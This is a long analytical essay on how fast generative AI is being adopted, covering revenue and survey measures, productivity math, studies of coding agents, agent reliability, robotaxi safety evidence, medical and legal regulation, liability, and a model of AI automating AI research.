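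Revenue is a useful measure of adoption because people rarely pay for things they don't use at all. AI companies often publicize a run rate, which scales up recent revenue to a full year. OpenAI's chief financial officer confirmed a rate of more than $20 billion for 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). More recent figures are higher but less certain. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relied on only one.

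Even confirmed revenue is an awkward measure of adoption, because prices change quickly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the price businesses pay for a million tokens, the fragments of text AI companies bill for, fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 late that summer. At the lower price, customers have to buy 69 percent more tokens to keep revenue level. Business spending on AI dipped in August, which might reflect these price cuts or engineers on holiday, and doesn't necessarily mean that firms used AI less. Revenue can also grow without any new firms adopting AI, if a few customers run AI systems around the clock.

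AI companies can also analyze the conversations on their own platforms. These logs record actual behavior, so they don't depend on users' memories. But a company usually doesn't know the user's occupation, and Bick and colleagues found that chat classifications assign too many chats to generic activities common to many jobs. A request to improve a paragraph might come from a lawyer, a nurse or a student, so logs are better for studying what people ask AI to do than for estimating how far it has spread through a profession.

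### Is the pace unusual?

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, finds the adoption of generative AI boringly normal. On his Substack, How to Think About Technology, he describes normal adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Hype encourages people to experiment. Early adopters show others what is possible, but most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to use. In the end, people trust their own experience more than the hype and stop using gadgets that disappoint them. When an employer imposes a tool, Vinsel considers the manager the adopter.

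The survey results fit Vinsel's account well, since experienced users find more uses for AI and people in the same job differ widely in how much they use it. But the account describes how people come to adopt a technology, and that process can be ordinary even when it happens unusually fast.

Generative AI has reached people faster than the internet or the PC did. More than 60 percent of working-age Americans used it within four years of ChatGPT's release. The internet needed about seven years to reach 60 percent, and the PC had reached 70 percent only after 22 years. According to the Harvard tracker, AI use at work reached about 44 percent in a third of the time PCs took, although the latest figure is lower.

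AI's lead over the internet comes mostly from its fast start. Growth after that can be compared using the odds of adoption, which grow at a constant rate on a logistic curve. For generative AI, the odds grew by about 39 percent a year between August 2024 and August 2026. For the internet, they grew by about 43 percent a year as it went from 20 to 60 percent of Americans, and for the PC by only about 12 percent a year between its third and 22nd years. By this measure, AI is spreading about as fast as the internet did and much faster than the PC.

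The other measures don't allow a fair comparison. Weekly user counts and token sales have no real counterpart in the 1980s, and subscription revenue is very different from revenue from the one-time sale of a machine. The Census figures cover firms, while the historical figures for PCs and the internet cover people. Hours of use would be the best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI may have spread more slowly than the PC, but the 1984 survey recorded only whether people used a computer.

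## Redesigning work, and whether software agents remove the need

A worker can use AI for hours every week and still not get much faster overall, because AI speeds up only some of the tasks in a job. Suppose one task takes up a share p of the working time, and AI makes it s times faster. The other tasks still take 1 − p of the old time and this one now takes p/s, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

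Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a lawyer spends 30 percent of her time on drafting and AI makes drafting ten times faster, she works 1/(0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times as fast as before. If drafting took no time at all, she would still work only 1.43 times as fast. No tool can double her speed unless it speeds up at least half of her work.

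The formula assumes that the other tasks stay the same, but AI can add to them. If checking the AI's drafts takes another 10 percent of the lawyer's old working time, her speed-up falls to 1.20, and if it takes 27 percent, she saves no time. Her firm can also change the other tasks, much as electrified factories rearranged their machines. It could, for example, send out routine letters without a partner's approval.

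### The tasks that remain

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to programmers in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026). They chose programming because AI is most capable there, adoption has been very fast and few regulations limit it. Earlier studies they cite found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time writing code. If coding became instant, the formula implies that developers at the bottom of that range would work 1.1 times as fast, and those at the top 2.6 times as fast.

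They describe the job as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI has compressed only the "execute" layer. Before anyone writes code, someone has to decide what it should do. A request to "let customers cancel online" leaves open who gets a refund and what happens to their data. The answers depend on what users want, what the firm can afford and what the law requires.

Many of these answers depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience and never write down. An engineer may know not to fix a bug because an important customer relies on it. An AI system could read every document in the firm without finding this out.

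Once the code is written, someone has to check it and answer for it. Checking takes much of the same tacit knowledge. Accountability is a social arrangement, since a firm can discipline an employee or sue a contractor, but not a program. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI no longer needed checking, societies could use laws and norms to keep people accountable for its work.

They claim that better AI alone will not remove the outer layers. This is most convincing for accountability, which people can insist on however good AI gets. It is less convincing for checking, because one reason they give for teams not shipping untested code is that today's AI is so unreliable, and that could change. They also argue that when AI learns to make one kind of decision, people move on to more valuable ones, so the top layer never gets thinner. But this assumes there will always be valuable decisions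 that people make better than AI.

### What happened when firms adopted AI

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

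By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was a 46 percent gain. Two other statistical methods gave gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

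The company's number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company dealt with this mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that people commented on also fell, from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but slower damage to the code might not show up in this measure. Open-source projects may have a similar problem, as *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review.

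So the company had to reorganize, as the history of electricity would suggest, but this took ten months instead of decades. Conditions there were also unusually favorable, because the company had many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

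Even a firm that writes much more code may not ship much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, since a comparison group from the same year would have contained many hidden AI users. The table shows the effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and of interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches. (An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal using software tools.)

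| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases of finished software | 10% | 20% |

Autonomous agents, which work without supervision until they finish a task, brought the combined increase from all three kinds of tool to 180 percent for commits and 30 percent for releases. Narayanan and Kapoor's June essay compares an eightfold increase in lines of code from interactive agents alone with the 30 percent increase in releases from all the tools together. Interactive agents alone increased releases by 20 percent, which makes their point slightly stronger. But agents tend to write longer code than people do, so counting lines overstates their contribution.

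Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen. The additional apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover them. The data exclude software that firms write for themselves and most software they sell to other businesses, where more code might be more useful.

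Their explanation is a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the one before, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21 percent, and ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, which is about the most that extra code alone can add. The real limit should be higher, because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

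The two studies suggest different reasons why the gains grow over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers gained more as they used AI more. This looks like learning, but the models also improved during those months, and the data cannot separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. Their gains declined, leveled off for months, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model. If better models cause most of the improvement, developers can write code faster without first learning new habits, and only the later stages of development have to catch up.

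Evidence from other industries is thinner. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on earnings, a share no higher than the year before. The effect may have grown at companies that already reported one, but these figures are not evidence that agents have quickly helped many more companies profit from AI.

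*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of a productivity J-curve in American manufacturing. In Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, companies that adopted AI in production became less productive at first, especially older companies. Earlier adopters that survived grew faster later on. The evidence mostly concerns older kinds of AI, which firms had to fit into physical production lines, so an agent that works entirely on a computer might cause less disruption.

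### Could agents skip the reorganization?

So far, most firms have used AI as a tool for their existing staff. Some people expect agents to be more like additional staff, whom firms already know how to take on. An agent can use the same browser, email and accounting software as a human employee. It needs no office space, and once one agent can do a job, the firm can run as many copies as its computing budget allows.

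Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms must do a lot of tedious work to fit a chatbot into their procedures, but that a "drop-in remote worker" would need much less. He thought such workers might arrive before firms had finished integrating weaker models, in which case AI's economic value could rise quite abruptly.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025). He thinks people blame slow diffusion to avoid admitting that AI still lacks important capabilities. If AI systems were like human workers, he argues, firms would take them on faster than they hire people. An agent could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with other agents. Hiring a person is also risky because it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas a copy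 of a proven agent should be as good as the original.

Patel argues that firms are adopting AI slowly because of what current AI can't do, so their pace is little evidence of how fast they would adopt something better. His argument doesn't assume that agents are ready now, and it challenges the forecast of slow change even if every study of today's firms is right.

Agents might also do the reorganizing. If they could document how a firm works, design a better way of working and put it in place, staff would spend less time on the redesign, and the dip in the J-curve would be shallower. If an old firm refused to change, a new one could build its business around agents from the start and possibly drive the old one out of business.

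If these arguments are right, p, the share of the job that AI covers, can get close to 1. If AI does its tasks ten times faster, the whole job gets 1.37 times faster when AI covers 30 percent of it, 5.3 times faster at 90 percent, and 9.2 times faster at 99 percent. The last few tasks matter most, and they are likely to depend on tacit knowledge and accountability.

The comparison between agents and remote workers holds up less well for tacit knowledge than for software. A new remote employee often needs months to learn how a company operates in practice, even with access to all its files. An agent could ask colleagues, as a person would, and it would have to ask only once if it could share the answers with its copies. But the copies would also share its misunderstandings, so they could all make the same mistake at once, which a large group of employees rarely does.

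Agents may be able to design a reorganization, but they lack the authority to impose one. Someone loses a job or a department in most reorganizations, and managers have to settle those conflicts. New firms avoid these conflicts, and the larger gains in newer code repositories suggest that such firms might have a real advantage. But they still need customers, and the app marketplaces show that producing many more products doesn't by itself attract more use.

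### Half a million lines in 11 days

The best single piece of evidence for the objection comes from Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. The translation took 11 days, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising. An engineer translating 500 lines a day would have needed about four years.

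The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner used four groups of 16 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rewrite 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust in about two days. Every batch of changes had to pass two reviews meant to find faults. The new program did not compile at first, so Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison found traces of the Rust version inside Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

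The port is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI compresses only the middle of the sandwich. It averaged almost 49,000 lines a day over 11 days, far more than one person can read carefully, so agents and automatic checks must have done most of the reviewing too.

But the task suited agents unusually well. The old code specified what the new code should do, and the compiler could detect many mistakes. Sumner had worked on Bun since 2021 and could supply the tacit knowledge. He also had strong reasons to make the project succeed and to describe it favorably. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

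Demonstrations by AI companies often leave out important details. In May 2026, Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Students often build toy operating systems, so the agents might have copied one. The Bun port is much better evidence because people use the result, but it is only one project, and people who abandon a port seldom write about it.

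Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has not replaced software engineers rests partly on layoff records. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. By late May 2026, according to their June essay, only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may underreport AI as a reason, but some also exaggerate it. When Snap's chief executive cited AI for about 1,000 job cuts that April, an activist investor had been demanding that the company cut costs.

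Layoff figures can also miss an effect on hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of programmers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. The measure leaves out the self-employed, so part of the slowdown may come from programmers starting businesses.

Employment figures are a poor test of whether agents can do engineers' work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to want far more software as it gets cheaper. If they are right, the number of engineers could grow even while agents take over most of what engineers do today. The figures support the first half of their title, "hasn't replaced", better than the second, "and won't".

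### Capability and reliability

An agent that can do a task may not do it every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. Narayanan is a co-author, so the study comes from people with a stake in the argument, but the method is detailed enough for others to repeat.

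The researchers borrowed four standards of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable agent gives the same result when it repeats a task (consistency), keeps working when its instructions or tools change slightly (robustness), can predict when it is likely to fail (predictability), and does little damage when it fails (safety). The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 airline customer service tasks. The researchers also reworded the instructions and deliberately made some of the software tools fail.

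The consistency score is meant to measure reliability separately from capability. If an agent succeeds in a fraction q of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2q − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, because nobody can predict which attempt will fail.

Overall reliability improved only a little in two years, although the models became much more capable. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many failed when the researchers reworded a request. The most recent models broke fewer rules. When agents broke a rule, they most often charged or refunded the wrong amount.

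Newer models estimate their average success rate more accurately than older ones, but on the general tasks they are no better at identifying which of their answers are wrong. If they could do that reliably, people would need to check only the doubtful answers. Until then, someone has to check every answer, even when a model is right 90 percent of the time and estimates that rate correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90 percent success rate may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes a ten-step job only 35 percent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants spread despite their unreliability because a person reviewed the code before it took effect. At He and colleagues' company, people now review a shrinking share of the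 code before it takes effect.

The study used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each. Its scores also leave out how often the agent succeeds, which matters to employers. An agent that improves from failing half its tasks to failing a tenth of them is far more useful, even if its remaining failures are just as unpredictable. The researchers didn't test Claude Fable 5, the model behind the Bun port, so they may have missed some recent progress.

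The port also suggests that a firm can get reliable work from unreliable agents. Sumner didn't need each copy of Claude to be right the first time, because other copies looked for its mistakes and the compiler rejected code that broke the rules of the language. But somebody had to design that process, which is itself a way of redesigning work. Such a process is also easier to design in software than in most offices. A law firm has no compiler to reject a contract that gives away too much, so it would need another way to catch such mistakes before it could leave agents unsupervised.

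## Learning, regulation and liability where errors are costly

Programmers can catch many of a coding agent's mistakes before the code reaches a customer. In driving and medicine, many mistakes appear only in use, where they can injure people. Developers in these fields therefore deploy a system on a small scale, watch how it fails, correct it, and expand to more places or harder conditions, repeating the process as it fails in new ways.

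How long each round of learning takes depends largely on how much harm a failure can do. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human in three hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the normal technology argument. Losing a game did no harm, and the rules determined who had won. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, compare this with self-driving cars, which also improved by collecting data on the road and then driving in more realistic conditions. That process took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

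### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Deaths are so rare per mile that test drives reveal little about them. If a car has a probability F of causing a death in any one mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below F, a developer must drive so far that a car with rate F would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

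(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1 per 100 million miles, a fleet of self-driving cars must drive about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 60 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles.

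Showing that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than human drivers' takes 300 million miles if there are no deaths, and about 474 million if there is one. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths observed. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

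The formula also assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep updating the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises this problem with Waymo's safety record in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Strictly, each new version would have to start again from zero miles. In practice, developers pool the miles from all versions and assume that newer ones are no worse.

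Regulators have to let driverless cars carry passengers before anyone can know how often they kill people. Waiting for certainty would also lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the model doesn't help a regulator who can't yet tell whether a car is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous.

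### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The service expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its research.

Uber and Cruise both left the self-driving car business after serious accidents. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and accused it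 of misrepresenting what had happened. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as an industry in which the safer firms won. They argue that a crash is easy to trace to a product failure, so it hurts the company's reputation at once. Second Thoughts suggests that companies that ignore the rules might outcompete careful ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. The same approach didn't work for Uber with driverless cars.

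The history fits the claim but is weak evidence for it. Waymo also had a head start and a very rich parent company, and a regulator, as well as customers or investors, did the decisive harm to Cruise. No one outside these companies knows how much safer Waymo was. IIHS found 50 Cruise crashes and 89 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would typically have reported to the police. But only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise.

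Waymo grew quickly once its service worked. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and said it would probably reach a million a week by early 2026. In November 2026 the company reported more than half a million. Weekly rides had thus grown 25-fold in about two years, then roughly doubled in the next 19 months. California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. However, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, notes that Waymo drives nearly half its miles in the state without a passenger.

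Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's count, they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95 percent, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

The IIHS study, an independent check on an earlier period, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. For all crashes that people would typically report, the reduction was 68 percent overall but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on company reports for the crashes, but the agreement on injuries makes it unlikely that Waymo's advantage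 comes only from its choice of method.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, apparently none of them Waymo's fault. Two happened before the end of June 2026. If both count, the 95 percent upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If neither counts, the limit is 1.1, barely matching that rate. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

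### A correction that failed

Waymo's crash comparisons cover only surface streets because it has driven too few miles on freeways. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, and its experience there shows how the loop works.

In April and May 2026, some Waymo cars failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, then gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another, in a separate incident, tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an imminent hazard and banned them from the state's freeways on November 11. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections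 work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo then paused all freeway rides, which it had offered in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Nobody was hurt in the incidents Waymo described on Route 101, and more than half a million weekly rides continued on other streets, so the damage stayed small. But a year after first carrying passengers on freeways, Waymo was again testing with specialists behind the wheel.

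Waymo's history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that learning is slow where errors are costly. It is weaker evidence that other uses of AI will take as long as driving did. Waymo spent its first 11 years on a problem that the AI of 2009 was far from able to solve, and a developer starting today has much better models. Passengers also had to change very little to use a robotaxi, so once the cars worked, the service could spread without the reorganization that factories needed when they switched to electricity.

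### Learning in simulation

With a good enough simulator, driving software could crash without hurting anyone, just as AlphaZero can lose a game without doing harm. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

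Simulation provides useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to study on the road. But unlike a simulated chess game, which is the same as a real one, a simulated street contains only what engineers knew to put in it. Second Thoughts describes Waymos that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another, annoying the neighbors. Simulating one car at a time would not have revealed the problem.

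Once a failure has happened, developers can simulate thousands of variations of it. For example, they can test a new program on every type of road closure before installing it in a car. Simulation therefore helps developers correct known failures more than it helps them discover new ones. If AI systems learned to build accurate simulators of traffic, patients or firms from existing data, developers would also discover new failures faster, and much of the argument that learning will be slow would no longer hold.

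### Medicine

In medicine, developers can use patient records as an inexpensive substitute for a simulator, running a model on old cases and comparing its predictions with what happened. Epic, which makes hospital records software, developed a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model seemed accurate in internal tests. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on their own hospital's patients. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

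One of the sepsis model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the old records, a prescription often meant that the doctor had recognized the sepsis, so the model was partly predicting a diagnosis from the treatment for it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why developers struggle to catch errors before deployment. But it also counts against their view that AI is adopted for consequential uses only after it has a track record, because hundreds of hospitals were using the model before outsiders checked it.

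Narayanan and Kapoor base that view partly on their review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They conclude that adoption in these fields lags decades behind innovation, and cite safety as a major reason. Another possible reason is that newer methods predict such outcomes no better, so switching to them would bring little benefit.

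The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI products as medical devices and has authorized more than 1,000, mostly for radiology. Manufacturers usually have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which rarely requires a trial of whether patients do better. The requirements for drug approval are much stricter. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes in advance, so that a manufacturer can update its software without a new application each time. Regulation causes less delay when it works this way, though a hospital still has to decide whether to buy the device and how to use it.

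Radiology is also the subject of the best-known failed forecast that AI would replace a profession. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than them within five years. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training positions in diagnostic radiology. Radiologists do more than read images, and doctors order more scans as scanning gets faster and cheaper. It is unclear from this case how much of the delay came from regulation and how much from the limits of the software, which might disappear sooner than the regulation.

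### Legal services

The regulation of legal services protects lawyers as well as clients. American states generally reserve legal advice for licensed lawyers, and most do not let anyone else own a law firm. A technology company can therefore sell a drafting tool to lawyers much more easily than a finished legal service to their clients.

Narayanan and Kapoor, with the legal scholar Justin Curl, applied their framework to law in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (February 2026). Even if AI can do legal work, clients may not pay less, because lawyers may keep the savings from faster drafting or lose them in an arms race with opposing firms. States could remove some of these obstacles by changing their rules. Arizona, for example, has allowed non-lawyers to own law firms since 2021. The delay in law therefore depends partly on politics, and there is no reason to regard all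 of it as a safety measure.

### Who pays when AI errs

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Doctors and lawyers who rely on AI also remain responsible for their professional judgment, and can lose a lawsuit or a license over a mistake that began with a model. They have good reason to check the model's output, which limits the time they save by using it.

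Companies cannot always leave the blame with a person, since a driverless taxi, for example, has no driver to charge. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Insurance can make such risks bearable if insurers know how to price them. They have data for Waymo's cars, which had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in a study covering 25 million miles. Insurers have no comparable record for generative AI, and they worry that a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. A business with such an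 exclusion has to pay for any harm out of its own funds or keep AI away from risky work. How much this slows adoption depends on how many insurers use the exclusions, which is hard for outsiders to tell.

The European Union is making it easier to sue manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects they introduce in later updates. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses, so it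 would not help a client who lost money because of a chatbot's bad legal advice.

Liability may eventually speed up adoption. If a tool clearly catches more cancers than doctors do alone, patients could sue a hospital for not using it.

### Use without approval

None of these rules stops a patient from asking a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British general practitioners in early 2024 and found that 20 percent used generative AI in clinical practice. Of those users, 28 percent asked it to suggest possible diagnoses, or just under 6 percent of all the doctors surveyed.

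In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion.

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. The health figure of 40 million a day alone makes that claim hard to defend. The figure comes from a company that wants to advertise its reach, and it includes questions about insurance forms and minor colds, but even a small fraction of it would be many serious questions.

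Whether informal use of chatbots in medicine counts as adoption depends on which conclusion is being tested. The forecast of slow economic change still holds, because a hospital whose doctors privately consult chatbots has the same departments, shifts and procedures as before, and the doctors still make the decisions, at least formally. The conclusion about safety is weaker, because a patient can stop taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice without any hospital reorganizing.

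Informal use also makes it harder to learn from errors. Robotaxi companies must report crashes to the federal government, but IIHS considers this system too weak to monitor a large expansion because companies do not have to report their mileage. There is no count of the medical questions people ask chatbots or of the resulting injuries. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that harms from social media are much harder to attribute than crashes. Harms from chatbot advice are similarly hard to attribute. A patient who gets worse after following the advice may never learn that it was wrong, and the developer may never hear of the case.

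## Whether AI that automates AI research breaks the pattern

An AI company that tests a new training method puts no patients or passengers at risk. If the experiment fails, the company has wasted some computing time and can try again the next day. AI systems might therefore learn to do AI research well before anyone lets them practice medicine, which could start the recursive self-improvement that the AI Futures Project expects.

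Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out AI that automates AI research. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe their argument about slow deployment as "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", though they doubt that methods will improve that fast. AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this reliance to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. They add that AI researchers have often clustered around popular ideas, and that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more papers, so a large increase in AI-written papers might add little.

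Gradual automation can still lead to explosive progress. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume ordinary improvements, each of which makes the next one come sooner, rather than a sudden jump in capability.

### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson start from the point at which AI systems can do all AI software research. They hold the number of computer chips fixed, so progress has to come from software, such as better training algorithms. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but further improvements also get harder to find.

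Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Total research must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, so every doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are now doing the work, which gives

time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

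If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays the same.

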